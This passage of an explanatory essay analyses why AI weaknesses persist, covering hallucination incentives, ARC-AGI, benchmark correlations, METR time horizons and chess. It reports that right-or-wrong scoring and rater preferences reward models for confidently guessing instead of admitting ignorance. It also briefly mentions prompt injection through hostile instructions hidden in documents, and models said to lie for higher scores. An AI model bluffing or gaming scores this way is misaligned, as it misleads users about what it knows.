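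2. Money: companies have spent heavily on it, or somebody has offered a large prize.
3. Time: the effort has lasted several years, so that more than one generation of models could benefit.
4. Comparable measurements, from early in that period and from now.

Few of the well-known weaknesses meet all four conditions, and some that did in 2025 were no longer weaknesses by late 2026.

### Why models make up facts

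Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Hallucination comes closest to a fair test case, since companies have been trying to reduce it for years and customers plainly want them to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a typical example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

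Their explanation, which comes mostly from OpenAI researchers, has one part about pretraining and another about what happens afterwards. For pretraining, they imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors. A base model can take this test if a program treats every statement that the model finds probable enough as valid. Kalai's team proved that, roughly,

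error rate of the model's own statements ≥ 2 × error rate in the sorting test

The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match its training data on average, which pretraining encourages. A model can tell good spelling from bad, and seldom misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays are arbitrary, so a model that can only guess which ones are real will sort half of them wrongly, and nearly all the birthdays it produces will be wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a base model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays, even if the data contain no errors.

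A model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know. The other part of the argument explains why post-training hasn't taught models to do so reliably. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, and a wrong answer costs c points, then

expected score of guessing = p − c × (1 − p)

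while "I don't know" scores zero.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | 1 point off | 3 points off | 9 points off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing scores better on average than abstaining, even if the guess is a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. With a penalty, guessing improves the average score only above a certain level of confidence, which is 50% for a one-point penalty, 75% for three points and 90% for nine. Kalai and colleagues propose including such a threshold t in every question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for an error. (They give the penalty at 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3.) They looked at ten popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that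 nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

The same problem arises when a right-or-wrong check supplies the reward in training. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with one right answer, five wrong ones and two admissions that it doesn't know. GRPO, the algorithm that compares answers within a group, would give them these advantages:

| Answer | No penalty | 1 point off for a wrong answer |
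|---|---|---|
| Right | +2.65 | +2.12 |
| "I don't know" | −0.38 | +0.71 |
| Wrong | −0.38 | −0.71 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, training discourages an honest "I don't know" exactly as much as a false answer. Deducting one point for a wrong answer is enough to make training encourage the honest response. Kalai and colleagues show in theory that guessing is the best policy under right-or-wrong marking, but they didn't train a model under both kinds of marking to measure the difference.

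### What happened with o3 and o4-mini

Two reasoning models that OpenAI released in April 2025 are an example of this. Their system card reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The last two columns are calculated from OpenAI's figures, assuming the model declined to answer whenever it was neither right nor wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
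| o1 (the previous model) | 47% | 16% | 37% | 31 |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 26 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | −12 |

OpenAI's o3 answered clearly more questions correctly than o1, but it also gave twice as many wrong answers, and o1 scores higher if each wrong answer loses a point. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false, and said more research was needed to explain the results. The company expected o4-mini to hallucinate more often because smaller models know less.

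OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares o4-mini with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many errors. Subtracting a twentieth of a point per error would reverse the order. Subtracting a full point would give scores of −51 and −4 per 100 questions, both below the zero a model would get by declining every question.

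The newer model had clearly learned to decline to answer some questions, and this lowered its accuracy by only two points. When it answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

### Hallucination in late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark in November 2025 that does penalise errors. AA-Omniscience gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, so scores run from −100 to 100. At first, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13.

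By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score in Artificial Analysis' ranking, which had risen to 33. GPT-5.5 gave the most right answers, 57%, but came third with a score of 20, which means it got about 37% of the questions wrong. In September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44. The next month, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with 54.

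The published figures allow a rough breakdown of two leading models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than any other model on the list. But when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer rather than no answer about two times in three, compared with about one time in nine for Gemini 4 Carbon. The companies behind both models can train very capable models, so the gap probably reflects how they weigh a wrong answer against no answer.

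A low rate of false answers is not enough to make a model useful. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in this version of the test, giving false answers to 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, but it ranked below the top three, so it got at most 48% of all questions right. In September, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. OpenAI had predicted that something like this was possible. A model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little has to judge how likely its answer is to be right.

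The rise from 13 to 44 in under a year suggests that pressure on developers can reduce the weakness. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the rise. Artificial Analysis published 10% of its questions and kept the rest private, and across 86 models the average score was 0.2 points lower on the published ones. Developers may still have trained on similar questions with similar penalties. That would be what Kalai and colleagues recommended, as long as the habit of declining to answer carries over to ordinary use.

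Chatbots still state falsehoods in ordinary use. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checkers Full Fact, put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were generally right, but that DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Several chatbots gave the right year for England's last major football trophy on some days and the wrong one on others. Some of these mistakes come from outdated information. A penalty for guessing wouldn't necessarily fix those, because a model may assign high confidence to a claim that is no longer true.

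### Whether some hallucination is unavoidable

Other researchers think hallucination has deeper causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI holds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always decline to answer. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they define hallucination differently. Xu's team count any mismatch between the model's output and the correct answer, including "I don't know", whereas OpenAI counts only confident false statements. The proof therefore shows that no model can answer every question correctly, but it shows little about how often a model must make confident false statements.

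*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that some errors are unavoidable and that incentives add more. One such incentive comes from human raters, who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hesitant one. A reward model trained on their choices will give bluffing higher scores, even where no benchmark is involved. A company that wants fewer false statements therefore has to accept some answers that its users will like less.

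### The five years that ARC-AGI held out

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A person solves an average puzzle in about 30 seconds. Chollet designed every puzzle to be different, so that a model couldn't solve them by remembering similar ones.

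According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a 2020 competition offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The winner's program searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In 2024 the foundation offered over $1 million, and the best result was 53.5%. The 2025 competition used a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, and the winner scored 24%. No entrant in 2024 or 2025 reached the 85% needed for the grand prize.

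During the same years developers made their language models vastly larger, but this hardly helped. The foundation reports that even the base models of March 2026 still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Training models to reason at length before answering did work. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a hidden set, or 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on about three quarters of the public practice puzzles. The rules allowed this, since the puzzles existed for practice and the test used others, but the score therefore combined a general advance in reasoning with specific preparation. Nobody can say how much each contributed without a version of o3 that had never seen the practice puzzles.

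The foundation believes that later models overfitted to both sets of puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence, the foundation cites a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the puzzles were presented as grids of numbers and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model's reasoning still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC-AGI does. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material, but the test doesn't show how much its score depended on this. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 90% on both sets, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

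The history of ARC-AGI-1 gives the difficulty account some support, because a different learning method removed the weakness after pretraining on ever more data had failed to. But for most of that time there was little incentive to fix it. Until 2024 the prizes never exceeded $100,000, which is very little for an AI company, and customers had no need for a model that could rearrange coloured grids.

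### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, with a prize of $2 million. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the player receives no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is

(actions a person needed / actions the model needed)²

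with a maximum of 1, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as a person earns 1% for the level. To save money, the organisers planned to stop a model after five times the human number, which would give any completed level at least 4%. Scores below 1% therefore suggest that models completed very few levels, and were not merely slow.

All the first models scored below 1%. The best got 0.37% in the results published at launch and 0.50% in the foundation's revised figures. The scores below come from the foundation's own tests, which used no tools made for a particular company's model.

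| Time | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

In the spring the foundation studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models often understood what a single action did but couldn't combine these observations to understand the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out within six steps that one action turned a bucket and another poured paint, but never realised that it had to aim the bucket first. The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Breakout. This looked like a basic limit of systems that learn from existing data, but it lasted only a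 few months.

The low scores were partly due to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In July the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material, its score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepted these settings as fair because OpenAI hadn't developed them for the test and offers them to all its customers. A similar change accounts for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, which TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing with Sol's 7.8%. On the standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%.

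Targeting and general progress could each explain that rise. A developer that wanted a high score had public sample games to study and a prize to win. It could also have trained a model on thousands of other games it built with hidden rules, each supplying an automatic reward. That training would have had to start with easy games, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, and the designers checked that a million random moves would not complete any level after the first. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI did any of this.

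However, the designers tried to make narrow preparation useless. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it played with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Astra's play also looks general. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact notation for each game to record the rules and plan its moves. With OpenAI's preferred settings, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

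Practice on similar games may well have contributed. If so, it taught the model to explore an unfamiliar game and infer its rules, which is the skill the test was meant to measure. But that skill might not extend far beyond small games with fixed rules and a definite goal. The foundation called the result progress towards generalisation but declined to call Astra a general intelligence. A test in a different format, such as learning to use an undocumented machine, would help to distinguish between the explanations.

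The result calls into question the view in the foundation's April paper that models reason well only in domains where they have enough knowledge and an exact check, and that they "remain bound to task-specific training". That view was too pessimistic if Astra had no special training for such games. If it did, the result is one of the selection account's clearest successes.

### Clocks and counting

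Reading an analogue clock is a popular example of what AI can't do, and the best model in Stanford HAI's 2026 report was wrong about half the time. The task is very easy to check. A program can draw a clock in any style, showing any time, so a developer could generate unlimited training examples with correct answers. The same is true of counting objects, since a program can draw 17 apples and record 17 as the answer.

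But these weaknesses are not a fair test, because there is little sign of heavy effort to fix them. No leading developer appears to have made clock reading a public goal, and few customers would pay for it. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for reading measuring instruments, and *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) set out to improve how models read dials. This academic work is still far less effort than companies have put into programming.

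Clock reading may also no longer be much of a weakness. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), a November paper about generating pictures of clocks, used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, alongside a specialised clock reader, to read the times shown in the generated images. The researchers probably wouldn't have chosen these models if they expected them to misread half the clocks. This evidence is indirect, and clean generated images are easier to read than a photograph of a station clock behind glass.

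A similar weakness in counting has already been overcome. In 2025 DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when Kalai's team asked it how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The model received the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason at length, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Longer reasoning doesn't always help with visual tasks. It didn't help with the photographs in Humanity's Sixth Sense, on which models remain far behind people, but that test is too new to show that the weakness has persisted despite efforts to remove it.

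### Self-driving cars

Driving meets the conditions better than any of these visual tasks, although most driving systems are not language models. In 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself along a desert course of about 140 miles. No vehicle got much further than seven miles. A year later DARPA doubled the prize, and five vehicles finished a course of similar length. Driving in traffic took far longer, despite billions of dollars of spending by companies. Google began its project in 2009, but its successor, Waymo, did not offer the public rides without a safety driver until 2020, in Phoenix. By 2025 Waymo was selling such rides in several American cities, within areas it had mapped.

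Measuring success was part of the problem for self-driving cars. Crashes are easy to detect, but serious ones are so rare that showing a car is safe takes an enormous amount of driving. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each death on the road. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no more dangerous than human drivers, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving that far without one. Simulators are much faster, but they include only the situations that somebody thought to model.

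The learning method was probably an obstacle too. People learn to drive with a few dozen hours of practice and can usually cope with a mattress in the road the first time they meet one. Driving systems have needed far more experience and still have trouble with rare events. This supports the difficulty account, but checking these systems is also slow, so it is hard to say how much of the delay each cause explains.

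### What kept each weakness alive

A weakness can survive heavy effort for several reasons, and most of them say little about whether current methods could learn the task.

| Obstacle | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| No good check | The safety of driverless cars | A faster measure that predicts serious crashes |
| A check that rewards the wrong thing | False statements under right-or-wrong marking | A penalty for errors |
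| Conflicting goals | Users want both confident answers and true ones | A decision about which matters more |
| An adversary who adapts | Hostile instructions hidden in documents | No single fix, since attackers look for new methods |
| A limit of the learning method | ARC-AGI-1 before reasoning models | A new method |

Models have become harder to manipulate with hostile instructions, but Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports late-2026 results that still vary widely between models, and none of the models listed resists every attack. The weakness can persist even as a model improves, because the test gets harder as attackers learn.

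A persistent weakness clearly favours the difficulty account only when it comes from a limit of the learning method. If a check rewards the wrong thing, the effort was aimed at the wrong target, and models became good at scoring points on tests that reward guessing, just as the selection account predicts. When goals conflict, the remaining weakness is partly a result of the developer preferring a competing strength. A missing or slow check is more ambiguous, because some checks are merely expensive to build, while others may be impossible.

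False statements involve more than one of these obstacles. A model can't learn a birthday that is missing from its training data, however much its developer spends on training, and search won't help if nobody has published the date. But models can learn to say "I don't know", as the change from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests. How often a model still guesses instead therefore depends largely on how its developer chooses to score it.

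## Selection compared with task difficulty

A single weakness is rarely enough to decide between the selection and difficulty accounts, because either can usually explain it. Comparing many kinds of task is a better test. It also provides the best evidence for the general-capability view, since models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others that seem to have little in common with it.

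Epoch AI measured this agreement with rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test. (Epoch AI's notes swap the last two figures, probably by mistake.) If coding and mathematics were unrelated skills, the correlation between categories should be far lower than 0.68.

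The age of the models explains part of this. A model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 on almost everything, so any two benchmarks that include both will tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI points out that rankings can differ more when a benchmark covers only recent models.

### One number for each model

Researchers often summarise such correlations with principal component analysis. For models scored on 12 benchmarks, it finds the single number per model that gives the most accurate estimates of all 12 scores across all the models. This number, called the first component, is a weighted sum of the scores. The second component is the number that most improves these estimates when used alongside the first, and it is uncorrelated with the first. Each component accounts for some share of the variance, meaning the differences between models' scores.

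If there are k benchmarks, all on the same scale, and every pair has the same positive correlation r, then

share captured by the first component = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If every pair among four benchmarks has a correlation of 0.6, the first principal component captures 70% of the variance. It captures only 25% if the benchmarks are uncorrelated, the same as each of the other components.

Greg Burnham reports in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that the first component captured about half the variance in Epoch's benchmark data. The largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science to 0.19 for the hardest part of FrontierMath. The component is therefore close to an ordinary average of the scores, and Burnham calls it "general capability".

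The index that Epoch AI publishes assumes a single ability from the start. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit more capable should score 88%. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average, a good fit for such a simple formula. They used a single number for capability for simplicity and don't believe that it fully describes a model.

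Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested how much of the agreement between the benchmarks comes from the models' release dates. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variance, and it still captured 77% after he subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark. Psychologists usually find 40–60% when they give people a range of mental tests. Models of the same age therefore differ mainly in how good they are overall, at least on these five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and code.

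Krakauer also found signs that the general factor was weakening. Across four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. As he acknowledges, the later group contains only four models, which is too few to establish whether the decline is real. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent ways, so the first component would capture at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated.

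### The component that separates Claude

Burnham's second component was much smaller. These benchmarks had the largest weights:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | +0.33 |
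| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Judges simple physics from a picture | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

Burnham first read this as being good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools, but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. A colleague looked at the table and said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5.

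OSWorld has a positive weight, even though models do its tasks from pictures of the screen. If Claude models had been bad at anything visual, the weight should have been negative. The positive weight fits a company that trained its models to operate software and cared less about videos and puzzles. It also fits the priorities Anthropic had announced for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Ho and colleagues found similar exceptions to their single-number formula. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Both analyses draw on Epoch AI's collection of scores, so this isn't independent confirmation.

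The statistical evidence for the Claude component is also weak. The component was only borderline significant when Burnham compared it with components from random data of the same shape. Many models had no score on many of the benchmarks, and he filled the gaps with averages from similar cases, which may have made related models look more alike than they are.

### One deep ability or many separate ones

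Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce a strong first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at superficially unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. They do so because customers want models that can do many things, and the scores rise together.

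These worlds can produce identical benchmark scores. Suppose a company's three successive models score 40%, 50% and 60% in each of mathematics, coding and vision. In the deep world, each release improved one underlying ability, while in the contingent world three teams each added ten points per release. The first component captures all the variance in both worlds. The scores would differ only if the company disbanded a team. Without the vision team, for instance, the vision score would keep rising in the deep world but stop rising in the contingent one.

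Claude looks a little like that experiment. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Burnham takes this as weak evidence for the contingent world. The component is borderline significant and much smaller than the general one, and it can't show how much of Claude's ability in mathematics came from transfer and how much from direct training.

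He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised data might be stronger evidence, since a company in the deep world would have less reason to buy a separate environment for each industry. But he acknowledges that a company might buy all that data even if training on a fraction of it would have been enough, particularly if it doesn't know how well the training generalises.

His proposed test is to find a benchmark for something unusual, make sure no developer has trained on it, and see whether the scores still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract the most attention, which biases the choice of benchmark.

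The experiments on small open models avoid this problem because the researchers knew what the models were trained on. The results fit neither world exactly, since training on mathematics improved some other skills and harmed others.

### Why a general factor doesn't imply an even profile

A general factor describes differences between models, not the unevenness between tasks that needs explaining. Suppose three models score 50%, 70% and 90% in mathematics and 10%, 20% and 30% at reading clocks. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one component captures all the variance. Yet every model is much worse at clocks, and the gap grows from 40 points for the weakest model to 60 for the strongest.

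Principal component analysis misses this gap because it first subtracts each benchmark's average, which removes whatever makes clocks hard for all the models. For the general-capability view to hold, therefore, correlations must be high and the same general improvement must also raise different skills at similar rates.

Adding people to the comparison reveals some of what is missing. In August 2026, researchers extended Epoch AI's index to include human test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts, and gave each model and group of people four abilities instead of one. On scores held out from the fitting, the four-ability version predicted far better than the single index. The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

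- fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI)
- scientific knowledge and reasoning
- agentic capabilities
- answering the kinds of questions found in older benchmarks

People and models had very different strengths. The best model scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 81.2% for experts in the relevant field. Skilled people from outside the field scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Human experts still outperformed the best models on abstract puzzles, but that comparison was made just before GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, so the lead may not have lasted.

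The four abilities are not firmly established. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed on the abilities only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The analysis gives good reason to doubt that one number can describe both people and models, but it doesn't prove that there are exactly four abilities.

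It also can't explain why the profiles differ. People may be better at abstract puzzles because the puzzles are hard for current learning methods, or because developers trained models on them less.

### Speeds of progress in different domains

If a single ability determined performance on every task, skills should improve at similar rates, even if some started at a lower level. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares these rates using nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's driving software. From these it estimates time horizons, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

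| Domain | Horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, science questions, programming | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

METR found a doubling time of three months for competition mathematics, which amounts to 16-fold growth in a year. A skill with a doubling time of 20 months grows by only about 50% over the same period. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slowing.

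Computer use was about two years behind but advancing at a similar speed. Difficulty could explain the delay, and so could a late start on training. The OSWorld paper reports that 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, which sounds like a narrow skill that practice could improve. But models also had short horizons on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure, so poor clicking probably isn't the whole explanation. The tasks are fairly simple for people. According to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, the median OSWorld task took people about 112 seconds and they succeeded about 73% of the time, compared with a little over 40% for the best systems at the time.

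These comparisons are rough. For some benchmarks, METR had only an overall score and had to assume how quickly success declines with task length. It also warns that benchmark tasks nearly always take little effort to score, which makes performance on them easy to improve by reinforcement learning, and that people may choose benchmarks for domains where they expect progress. The benchmarks include few of the skills needed for management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR's data therefore hardly cover work that is valuable but difficult to check, where the selection and difficulty accounts most need testing.

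METR's newer measurements are more informative about programming than about other fields. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses a revised set of tasks and puts the horizon's doubling time at 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. The trend since 2019 combines two sets of tasks because METR didn't test models from before 2023 on the new one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it still updates, mostly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

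Research mathematics shows how quickly a checkable skill can improve. A program can mark the answers to FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath collection. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

FrontierMath's Tier 4 changed while scores on it were rising. It started with 50 problems, and Epoch AI's corrected version of June 2026 has 43. The corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the full set would be only about 9% on the rest, so the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

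This result counts against any version of the selection account in which models excel only at skills that customers pay for, because few businesses buy solutions to research problems in mathematics. But developers had other reasons to train for mathematics, since it brings a company prestige and its benchmarks are widely reported. The result also shows that a task that is extremely hard for people need not stay hard for current learning methods.

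### Chess as a test case

Programming can't show which of the possible causes makes models good at a task, because it is easy to check and commercially valuable, and models are heavily trained on it. Chess helps separate ease of checking from commercial value, because a program can judge moves better than any person but hardly anybody pays a language model to play.

Some documentary evidence supports Karpathy's story that chess data made GPT-4 a better player. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) confirms that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all by players with an Elo rating of at least 1800, the level of a strong club player. Each game record lists the players and then their moves. In Carlini's example, the heading names Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen and the first move is "e4". When asked to continue the text, the model wrote "e5", a standard reply.

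The comparison between companies also fits this explanation. Willison (2024) recounts in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that the blogger Dynomight tested a range of models and found nearly all of them terrible at chess. The exception was OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and no other company's model had shown any talent for the game.

But the best player belonged to the older GPT-3.5 generation, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that new data made GPT-4 good at chess. Dynomight came to think that the chat format was hiding the skill, because the instruct model continues a text, whereas a chat model has to treat the game as a conversation. GPT-4o played almost as well once Dynomight gave it three examples and had it repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one. *Rauno's Shortform* adds that many of GPT-4's losses to the older model came from illegal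 moves. A low score can therefore mean that a model still has a skill but later training has made it harder to use.

In a more direct experiment, with less doubt about the data, a model with only 50 million parameters learned to play chess at about 1300 Elo after one day of training on nothing but five million game records. Chess at that level evidently isn't hard to learn by imitation. When a far larger model can't match it, its developer probably didn't include enough games or didn't preserve the skill in later training. This supports the claim that developers' choices matter.

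Chess puzzles are a better test of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 new positions, each with a single best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. The program that makes the puzzles finds about one suitable position in every five simulated games, so a developer could generate as many as it wanted for training. When the benchmark launched in December 2025, no frontier model had reached 40%. Five chess players each tried 20 of the puzzles, and the best two got 75% right. Their puzzles were slightly harder than average, at least for models.

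The selection account predicts low scores on tasks that are checkable but neglected, and some evidence suggests that training raises those scores. In 2025, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chess, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and reported that it outperformed the leading open reasoning models. Those models hadn't had the same training, so the comparison favored the smaller model, but the result shows that a small model could learn the skill.

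General ability matters in chess too. In *LLM Chess* (2025), models played full games against a weak opponent. Many leading models failed to finish their games or to win consistently, but reasoning models did clearly better. If their developers hadn't trained them on chess, this advantage transferred from other kinds of reasoning. Some of it may come from following instructions more reliably, since a model can't finish a game if it keeps proposing illegal moves.

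Epoch AI's early puzzle scores had a similar problem. An audit found that several versions of Claude often ran out of tokens before submitting an answer. In October 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of the test that prompts models to answer immediately when this happens, and reran the models. Scores were broadly similar, so the fault probably wasn't the main reason for the low results.

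Models scored 97.6% on FrontierMath in September 2026 and under 40% on the chess puzzles in December 2025. Both are checkable and neither earns much money, but developers cared only about FrontierMath, which might explain the gap. However, models improved at many things in those nine months, so a fair comparison would use the same models on both tests.

### Valuable work without a quick check

Law is close to the opposite of chess, because clients pay a great deal for legal work but legal arguments are hard to score. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan speculates that this difficulty limits AI in law. A model can play millions of games of chess and learn at once which moves were good, but nobody can give immediate and accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. If he is right, the lack of a verifier limits AI in law, rather than anything special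 about legal reasoning.

If he is right, money can't buy the skill directly, only substitutes for a check, such as rubrics. But the fine-tuned models wrote better literary prose than trained writers, which shows that a task that is hard to check isn't necessarily hard to learn if there are good examples to imitate.

### When developers choose tractable tasks

If developers mostly choose tasks where performance is easy to improve, even a perfect record of training effort wouldn't show how much of the models' success is due to that effort. Effort and success would be correlated partly because both depend on how tractable the task is, a problem statisticians call confounding.

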